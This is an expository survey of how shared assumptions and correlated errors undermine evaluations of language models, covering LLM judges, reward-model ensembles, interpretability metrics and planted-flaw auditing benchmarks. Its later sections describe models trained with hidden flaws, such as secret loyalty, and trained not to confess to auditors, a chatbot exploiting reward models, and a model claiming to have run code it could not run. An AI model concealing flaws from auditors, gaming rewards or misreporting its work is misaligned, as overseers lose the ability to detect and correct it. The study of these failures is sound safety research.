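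Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a simpler explanation. A model that gets a question wrong may be bad at judging any answer to it, whoever wrote it. They repeated four earlier studies and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge's vote changed. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the other model's answer. In one dataset, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time, which was 17.8 percentage points less often than it voted for other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained, for example among larger Qwen models on multiple-choice questions.

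When a model grades its own answers, approving a wrong answer inflates the score by the same amount whether the model favours its own work or can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models judge answers more accurately on tasks they are good at. A model that grades itself is therefore likely to be least reliable on the questions it gets wrong.

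Recent models still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

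The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges had a positive bias. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Rank bias, in places | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column alone would be misleading, because the other judges liked Claude Opus 5's answers best and the Qwen models' answers least. Rank bias avoids this problem by comparing verdicts on the same answer, but it is limited when the other judges already rank a model's answers highly. They placed Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus 5's rank bias could not have been much more than one place.

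Hiding the names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways. A model presumably rates highly the kind of answer it writes, so it can prefer its own work without recognising it.

The physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete, so nobody could say which judges were right. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because the ranks from 1 to 8 must average 4.5, and the ranks they gave their own answers averaged about 3.4.

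### Judges related to a model's teacher

Choosing a different model as the judge may not remove the bias, because preferences can also pass between related models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a small "student" model learns from answers written by a larger "teacher", and the judge is the teacher or a model related to it.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, was trained on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two students' answers to benchmark questions. The *preference leakage score* measures by what percentage each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50,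 or 20%.

The researchers then varied how closely the judges were related to the teachers:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The results varied with the student and teacher models. The score was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so using the same model as teacher and judge doesn't always produce a measurable bias.

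The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers. But the answers did contain traces of the teacher, because a small classifier trained to identify which of three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style explains a good part of the bias. A developer might not know that a student and a judge are related, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

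### Similar models, similar mistakes

Models without a known family connection can also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and c_exp is what this probability would be if their mistakes were unrelated. The correction is necessary because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models that each get 90% of questions right would both be right on 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90.5%, κ is about 0.5.

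Nine models judged the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on their own knowledge, but the researchers knew each model's accuracy from a multiple-choice version of the questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

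The effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging will mark that falsehood as correct. This probably explains some of the result, although the study can't prove it, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If that continues, a more capable judge could make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to detect.

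### When one model labels a feature and another scores the label

Interpretability researchers use language models to label features in bulk, and often use language models to grade the labels too. In *simulation scoring*:

1. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label such as "text in Portuguese".
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the label and some passages and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word.
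3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, uses Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator, with predictions from 0 to 10. According to its title, pipeline choices account for most of the variation in such scores.

The actual activations come from the network under study, so the explainer and simulator can't get a high score just by agreeing with each other. A high score shows that the label helped the simulator predict the feature's activity on those passages, but the label can still be wrong. Suppose the feature responds to Galician, a language closely related to Portuguese, and the explainer mislabels it as a Portuguese feature. If the simulator also mistakes Galician for Portuguese, it will predict high activity on the Galician passages and the wrong label will score well. The label would score poorly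 with a simulator that could distinguish the two languages. Passages in real Portuguese would also expose the error if the test included them.

According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), simulation scoring traditionally uses only passages that activate the feature. The paper recommends using several scoring methods because each can fail in a different way. But fuzzing, the alternative that agreed best with simulation, largely repeats the same test of whether the label predicts which words activate the feature. Neither method shows whether a feature that responds to flattery, for example, has any effect on the model's answers.

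Sometimes the scorer may not need the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate claims about interpretability. Partly random dictionaries also scored nearly as well as trained ones on automated labelling, which is another reason for caution.

The risk of shared knowledge is greater when a model does more of the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that designed and ran experiments to find out what each component of a circuit does. They tested it on six circuits that people had already analysed. A GPT-5 judge matched each of the agent's explanations to a published description, and the agent did fairly well.

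One of the six was the circuit in GPT-2 that completes a sentence with the right name. Claude listed specific attention heads and their roles when the researchers asked about this circuit directly, without any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the published analysis. The agent could therefore have repeated the literature, and a judge that had memorized the same literature would have accepted the answer.

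To test whether the agent was working purely from memory, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results by increasing amounts. If it had been, its score would hardly have changed. The score stayed fairly steady until the results were about 70% noise and then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Memory might still have contributed, because the agent did well even with a lot of noise.

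The published descriptions can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in another model as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately could get a lower score as a result.

They therefore tried a metric that uses neither a judge nor published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The metric checks whether heads that the agent grouped together are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. On the name-completion circuit, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and the human experts' groups scored 0.21. The agent can score low on this metric even if a language model would judge its answer correct. But the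 metric tests only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly, describe every group wrongly, and still score well.

### Why more judges may add little

Adding judges is an obvious remedy, and it would work well if their errors were independent. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

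(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 1.7, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's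 majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Even with access to the right answers, the established, more sophisticated methods of combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

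Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among more capable judges. Their judges chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
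| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five small models, one prompt each | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the second row come from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Their majority vote was still the most accurate. The effective number measures how much the judges add to each other, so a panel of weak judges with varied errors can have a high effective number and still be wrong more often than one good judge.

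On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three judges averaged only 71% accuracy, and their error correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

A panel's independence from the method is separate from its judges' independence from each other. Three judges that repeat each other's mistakes but not the method's would be as useful as one independent judge. If they all share the method's mistakes, they can unanimously approve results that are wrong.

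Research on *reward models* shows what happens when a method optimises against such a panel. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers train chatbots to get high scores from it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble. In one version, the models shared the same initial training on general text and differed only in the random seed for their later training on preferences. In the other, the initial training also used different seeds.

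Ensembles did better when their reward models differed in initial training. When these ensembles chose the best of many candidate summaries, their choice beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose models shared the same initial training and 85.3% for a single reward model. But the evaluator that produced these figures had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated with a language model that hadn't seen those data, they found more cases where further training made the chatbot's answers worse.

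The ensembles also failed to prevent exploits that all their members rewarded. In the human preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy.

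Averaging reward models' scores can't remove an error they share. If each score is the true value plus a shared bias b and its own random error, averaging over more models shrinks the random error but leaves b unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that a chatbot trained with a biased ensemble converges on the behaviour that the biased average rewards.

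### Checking judges where their errors would coincide

A team can still use a related judge if people have checked it on the cases where it would be expected to share the method's mistakes. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4. They collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They then calculated

error bias = (share of pairs lost by the student that the judge awarded to it) − (share of pairs won by the student that the judge awarded to its rival).

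An unbiased judge would have an error bias of about zero, and a team could then use it despite the relationship. GPT-4 scored 17.8. Adding a warning about the bias to the prompt did not help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers. A correction based on a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3. Measuring the bias therefore allowed the researchers to correct more than half of it, though they describe the results as preliminary.

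High overall accuracy would not have been enough, since a judge can be right about most answers and still be wrong about a particular student's. Having people check only the items on which judges disagree would also miss the errors the judges share. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. A random check of 50 unanimous verdicts would have found four or five errors on average, and the chance of finding none would have been less than 1%.

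Finding out that errors exist takes far fewer labels than measuring a model's accuracy precisely. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

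## Tests with planted answers

Researchers can plant a known answer in test data or a test model they build, so they don't need a judge or a substitute metric. Zhou and Shah did this by planting words in film reviews. But if researchers choose a form for the planted answer that follows the method's own assumption, the method will find the answer even if the assumption is false of real models.

### The inverse crime

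Physicists and imaging researchers have long known this problem. They often infer a hidden cause from measurements, such as an object's shape from its echoes. To test a program that does this, they simulate the echoes of a known shape and check whether the program recovers it. In a 1992 textbook on scattering, Colton and Kress coined the term *inverse crime* for using the same mathematical model to simulate the data and to invert them. They advised that the simulation have "no connection" to the inversion. Wirgin's *The inverse crime* (2004) examines that advice with simple algebra.

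Suppose a program estimates a property p from a measurement d and assumes that d = p, but in this invented example real objects follow d = p + 0.2p². If p is 0.5, the real measurement is 0.55, so the program's estimate is 10% too high. If a researcher instead tests the program on a measurement simulated with its own model, d is 0.5 and the estimate is exactly right. This test would show no error for any p, however large the neglected term.

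Wirgin concludes instead from such examples that people who want accurate estimates shouldn't invert data with a model that differs from the one that produced the data. That is true, but the test is meant to show how the program will do on real objects, whose physics nobody can choose.

Wirgin argues more persuasively that a program can fail even when it inverts data generated by its own model, and that such failures are useful. For example, a program that locates a mirror from a reflected wave can find several positions that fit a single measurement equally well, because the wave repeats. If the mirror is at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, one frequency might leave 0.3 and 0.8 as candidates, and another 0.3, 0.63 and 0.97, so only 0.3 fits both. A researcher can discover this ambiguity, and the need for a second frequency, without any realistic data.

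*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging the body's interior from electrical measurements, accepts the same-model test as a first check for faults in the program. For later tests it recommends an independent simulator, or at least a much finer grid that doesn't simply subdivide the program's own. *AdjointFlow* (2026) takes a similar precaution by training on data from an eighth-order numerical scheme for simulating waves and testing partly on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. This can reveal whether the program depends on numerical details, but not whether the wave equations are wrong, because all the schemes approximate the same equations.

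### One concept planted in two ways

A *linear probe* looks for a concept in a model's activations by computing a weighted sum and answering yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. It works well if the model represents the concept as a single direction. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on artificial activations with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The four combinations are equally common, and the researcher can plant the concept in either of two ways:

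| x₁ | x₂ | Concept planted as "x₁ is active" | Concept planted as "exactly one is active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no |

With the "x₁ is active" planting, the probe "x₁ > 0.5" is always right, and a little noise in the activations would hardly matter. With the "exactly one is active" planting, no linear probe can get all four combinations right. Its weights w₁ and w₂ and its threshold t would have to satisfy

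0 ≤ t, w₁ > t, w₂ > t, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding w₁ > t and w₂ > t gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. Every linear probe therefore gets at least one combination wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75%. The probe "x₁ + x₂ > 0.5" reaches 75%, failing only on (1, 1).

A probe that can also use the product x₁x₂ gets 100% with either planting, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one coordinate is active and 0 otherwise. A researcher who tried only the single-direction planting would see no difference between the two probes and might sensibly choose the simpler one. Neither planting shows how a real language model stores the concept.

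### Synthetic activations for dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, plant features on a much larger scale to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. They generate an activation as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each feature, with some of the numbers correlated. Switch the feature on if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be.
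2. Give each active feature a random strength, usually around 4 or 5.
3. Switch off any feature whose parent is off, so that "golden retriever" can't be active without "dog". If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random. Scale each child's strength with its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength cᵢ and add everything up, with a constant b: a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

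This benchmark includes several complications that simpler synthetic tests leave out. Its features overlap because there are far more of them than dimensions. The most common feature starts with a 40% chance of being active, and the rarest with a one in 2,000 chance. But the last step relies on the same assumption as SAEs, that every feature is a fixed direction and an activation is a sum of those directions. No feature takes the form "exactly one of two directions is active".

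As the small example suggests, linear probes trained with the correct labels do almost perfectly on these data. They average 0.974 on the F1 score, which penalises both missed features and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best SAE scores about 0.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "lower-bound test". If an SAE fails on it, the representation can't explain the failure, because the features really are directions, so the SAE is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that the SAE will work on one. The SAE might have succeeded only because the features were directions, and the test provides no evidence about whether a language model's features are.

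The argument from failure holds only if the planted task is no harder than the real one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how much correlation or hierarchy to include. They also give their SAEs only 4,096 entries for the 16,384 features, reasoning that SAEs for language models are also too small to hold every feature. An SAE that failed because the hierarchy was exaggerated might do better in practice. Their comparisons between SAE designs seem fairly safe from this objection, since the overall pattern stayed the same when they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees.

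### Models with built-in circuits

To plant a circuit, researchers have to control how a model computes its answer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. Miller and colleagues' tiny model, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x", was compiled this way.

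The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others. The "x" model has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one records whether the current character is an "x", and one holds the running share. A tool designed to find one variable per direction will find that here, but trained networks probably pack many overlapping features into the same space. Most of the compiled weights are also zero. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the models are "not necessarily realistic", and experiment with compressing them so that the variables have to share dimensions.

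Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train their models instead of compiling them. They assign each step of a known program to a component of a new network. During training, they replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input, and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program's would if the matching step were replaced in the same way. They also replace the activity of components with no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components ended up performing part of the computation.

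The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. But the circuits are planted using resampling, a kind of replacement that circuit searches often use too, so Gupta and colleagues checked the finished models with other ablations. With mean ablation, only components of the planted circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, other components did too. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, but concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true".

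The planting may also have affected which search methods did well. ACDC, which makes the replacements directly, clearly beat EAP, which only estimates their effects from gradients. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every replacement check. EAP might therefore do better on an ordinary model. The small gradients didn't hurt every gradient method, since EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC.

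Gupta and colleagues make a version of the lower-bound argument. They say that a method that can't find these simple circuits won't give faithful results on large models. The argument doesn't work if the method failed because of unusually small gradients, since planting the circuits may have made the gradients small.

### Models with planted flaws

In AI safety, a *model organism* is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. They can then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, and three of four auditing teams found the flaw.

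For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different planted flaws, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

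The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which has another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue. The gain came mostly from the models trained on documents, where the success rate was above 80%. It was modest on the models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared on those that also had the stronger training against confession. Tools that read a model's activations similarly raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. A team that had planted its flaws only through documents would have rated these tools much more highly.

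*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such easy successes. Researchers usually plant a flaw by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on data about one subject. Minder and colleagues ran 33 such models and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original over the first few words, then translated it into vocabulary. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary", even though the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

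An AI agent that saw these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that did not see the differences identified it for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that looks for such traces may therefore succeed because of how researchers plant flaws, and may miss a flaw that a model picked up during ordinary training.

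The traces look like overfitting. Every training example shares the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always favoring that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in one model it also weakened the planted beliefs.

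A weaker flaw is harder to find, so a fair comparison between training methods has to hold the flaw's strength constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training recipes to plant each quirk in small models, and adjusted the recipes so that the models showed it about equally often. They also trained "students", which started from a different base model, on the first models' answers. The table shows how often an auditor identified the quirk with the help of an activation oracle.

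| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Average of the directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Building the quirk into that stage probably comes closest to how a real flaw would arise, and it usually made the quirk harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters, and three benign quirks can't represent every flaw an auditor might look for. But the differences between planting methods are large enough that a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which method the researchers used.

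### Certainty about the answer or realism

Designers of planted tests can't be sure that a realistically trained model learned what they intended. They can force a model to learn a particular flaw or algorithm, but then it may not resemble a model that learned something similar by itself.

Training a flaw into a model doesn't always ensure that the model clearly shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used seven of the smaller models released with AuditBench in its experiments, selected by how clearly each showed its documented flaw. If a planted flaw hardly shows, an auditor who finds nothing wrong could be right about the model's behaviour and still fail the test.

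In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) openly give up some realism to be certain of the right answer. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a random rule that uses between one and four of ten listed facts. Because the rule is known, an auditor's answer can be checked exactly. When the models gave no explanation for their decisions, or a false one, gradient-based attributions improved predictions of further decisions by three to five percentage points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it seems about to produce. Zhong and colleagues argue that these negative results are informative because tools that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to work in a real audit.

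*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the setting was favourable. Training on one-word answers had damaged the models, which wrote worse chat responses and unnatural reasoning. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with the same rules, using preference training, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens had failed partly because the original training damaged the models.

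They recommend measuring such damage and reducing it by *merging*, which averages the weights of the flawed model and the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_flawed.

Merging the flawed model with the original at a q of 1 leaves the flawed model unchanged, and a q of 0 restores the original. In one medical model, trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at 0.8 as at 1 and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Merging can therefore undo some of the damage before it removes the flaw.

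Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommend, has worked less consistently. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on the mixed data. The quirk was harder to find with mixing in two pairs, easier in two and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is a specific need, because it left traces of its own. After training on one such mixture, a model used bullet lists in 11.1% of its reasoning texts, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their medical models had hardly any readable traces before mixing, so there were few for it to remove.

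Measures of realism can bring the circularity back, this time by biasing the test against a technique. One of Wang and colleagues' measures translates activation differences into words, much as Minder and colleagues did, and counts a model as natural if the words don't reveal the flaw. If a designer kept only the models that passed and then used them to evaluate the same technique, it would be bound to do badly. Wang and colleagues warn that people could optimise too hard for their measures. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, and reporting how strongly each model shows its flaw. This makes a tool's success less likely to depend on one artefact, though all the ways of making the models could still differ from real training in the same respect.

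Another option is to use flaws that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues' method trains a small part of a model on blatant examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model with a hidden tendency will learn it faster. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B. Another team had already found, using a large automated search for prompts, that this model sometimes claims to have run code it had no means of running. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model's score for fabricating results reached 64% of what full training produced, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

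Artificial traces can't explain that result, but the answer key is less certain. The anger and the drug advice count as absent only because the search found no prompts that triggered them. Fabricating results may also just be easier to learn than either. Comparing models can test this, and Kane and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, with two models not known to do so. With 15% to 25% of the parameters trained, Gemma became about as distressed as after full training, while the other two did not.

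## Is a shared assumption always a fault?

Even a test that uses flaws nobody planted assumes something, and the people who design tests often share assumptions with the people who design methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent philosophers have asked what harm there is in relying on a theory if the theory is correct. Brown, in *Circular Justifications*, observes that it is common practice to reject a circular justification out of hand. The case against shared assumptions needs more than the word "circular", and we can set it out in three steps:

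1. A score supports a claim about a method only if the score would probably have been lower had the claim been false.
2. If the method and the metric share an assumption, the score would not have been lower had the claim been false.
3. The score therefore does not support the claim.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending a metric that shares the method's assumption has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion covers fewer cases than it seems to.

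### Bugs and failed training

Premise 1 is close to Bayes' rule, but slightly too strong. A score gives a claim some support if the score is even slightly more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, though, the support is weak.

A more serious objection is that shared metrics do catch mistakes. Suppose a programmer who is debiasing word vectors forgets to scale the gender direction g to length 1, and g has length 2. The debiased word's projection is then

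w′ · g = w · g − (w · g)(g · g) = w · g − 4(w · g) = −3(w · g).

The bias has tripled and changed sign. The metric is always zero when the code is correct, so a nonzero value immediately reveals the error. Similarly, an explained variance of 0.1 would show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had failed to train.

This objection works because a claim about a method can be false in two ways. The method may not satisfy C, the condition it was built to satisfy, or it may satisfy C while A, the step from C to the target property, is false. Suppose that a method has the target property exactly when C and A both hold, that C and A are unrelated, and that the metric checks C perfectly. A reader's belief in the method then changes as follows:

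| Chance that C holds | Chance that A holds | Belief before the test | Belief after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A high score can double the reader's belief if C was in real doubt. But it can never raise that belief above the probability that A holds, and it barely changes it if the method's construction nearly guarantees C. Premise 1 therefore still holds, but premise 2 is true only when C holds and A is false. The argument shows only that the score gives no support to A.

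Support for A has to come from elsewhere, and sometimes it does. In *Testability and Candor*, Roush (2005) studies theories that lack candor, meaning that they affect the reliability of their own tests. In one example, a caricature of psychoanalysis, a patient rejects the analyst's account of her and the analyst takes the denial as a sign of repression, so her testimony can't count against the theory. Roush argues that suspicion is the right default in such cases, but that independent evidence for the test's assumptions removes the problem. She also holds that a theory that lacks candor in one test may be perfectly testable in another. In the table, independent evidence that raised the chance of A from 0.50 to 0.95 would make the same high score far more valuable.

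### Experiments that contradict their own theory

Premise 2 is also open to a more general doubt, which philosophers have debated since Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989) asked *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory*. They answered that it can if the theory of the apparatus is distinct from the theory under test. A mercury thermometer meets this condition only if someone calibrates it independently. Brown (1993) replied in the same journal with *A Theory-Laden Observation Can Test The Theory*. The strongest reason to think it can is that an experiment that presupposes a theory can still produce results that contradict it.

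*The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (Franklin, 2015) describes experiments that were designed in a theory's own terms and still counted against it for a decade. Around 1930, Neville Mott used Paul Dirac's theory to predict that electrons scattered twice from heavy nuclei would show a forward–backward asymmetry of about 10%. Physicists designed a series of experiments around this prediction and failed to find the effect. The only results from the 1930s that agreed with Mott were fraudulent. The experiments turned out to be faulty, and physicists found the asymmetry after correcting them in the 1940s.

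Another of Franklin's examples shows what it takes for premise 2 to be true. Physicists at Fermilab planned an experiment that would record a collision only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. At the time, most physicists assumed that interactions called weak neutral currents did not exist. These interactions produce no muon, so the apparatus would have discarded every counterexample. Theorists pointed this out, and the team changed the design before running the experiment. The experiment became one of the first to discover neutral currents.

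Developers who use a filter's own classifier to look for the filter's leaks are repeating the original Fermilab design. A circuit search scored by its own ablation can at least get a low score, but only if it fails to find a circuit satisfying C. A metric can test A only if it can give a low score even when the search succeeds.

Sometimes the shared assumption affects the result too little to do harm. *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism* (Ritson and Staley, 2020) describes an example from the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists have several competing descriptions of how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. To turn collision counts into a measurement, they simulate collisions, which requires one of these descriptions. They then use the measurement to choose between the descriptions.

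In 2016 physicists measured the ratio of positive to negative W bosons, particles produced in these collisions, as 1.295, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.003 and a further uncertainty of 0.010 from their assumptions and equipment. The result favoured one description over a rival, although some of the simulations had used an earlier version of that same description. Ritson and Staley argue that this circularity was harmless because the physicists had worked out how much the choice of description mattered. It changed an important correction factor by only about 0.1%, out of a total uncertainty of nearly 2%. Had it mattered much more, the error bars would have been too wide for the result to favour any description.

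### Using the same data twice

Researchers who reuse data are in a similar position, since the earlier use can make a later success more likely. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, reject the common rule that using data twice always invalidates a test. The *t*-test, one of the most common tests in science, calculates

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n),

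where μ₀ is the average under the hypothesis being tested. It uses the data at least three times, to get the sample size n, the average x̄ and the spread s. The test is valid because statisticians have worked out how t varies when all three come from the same sample.

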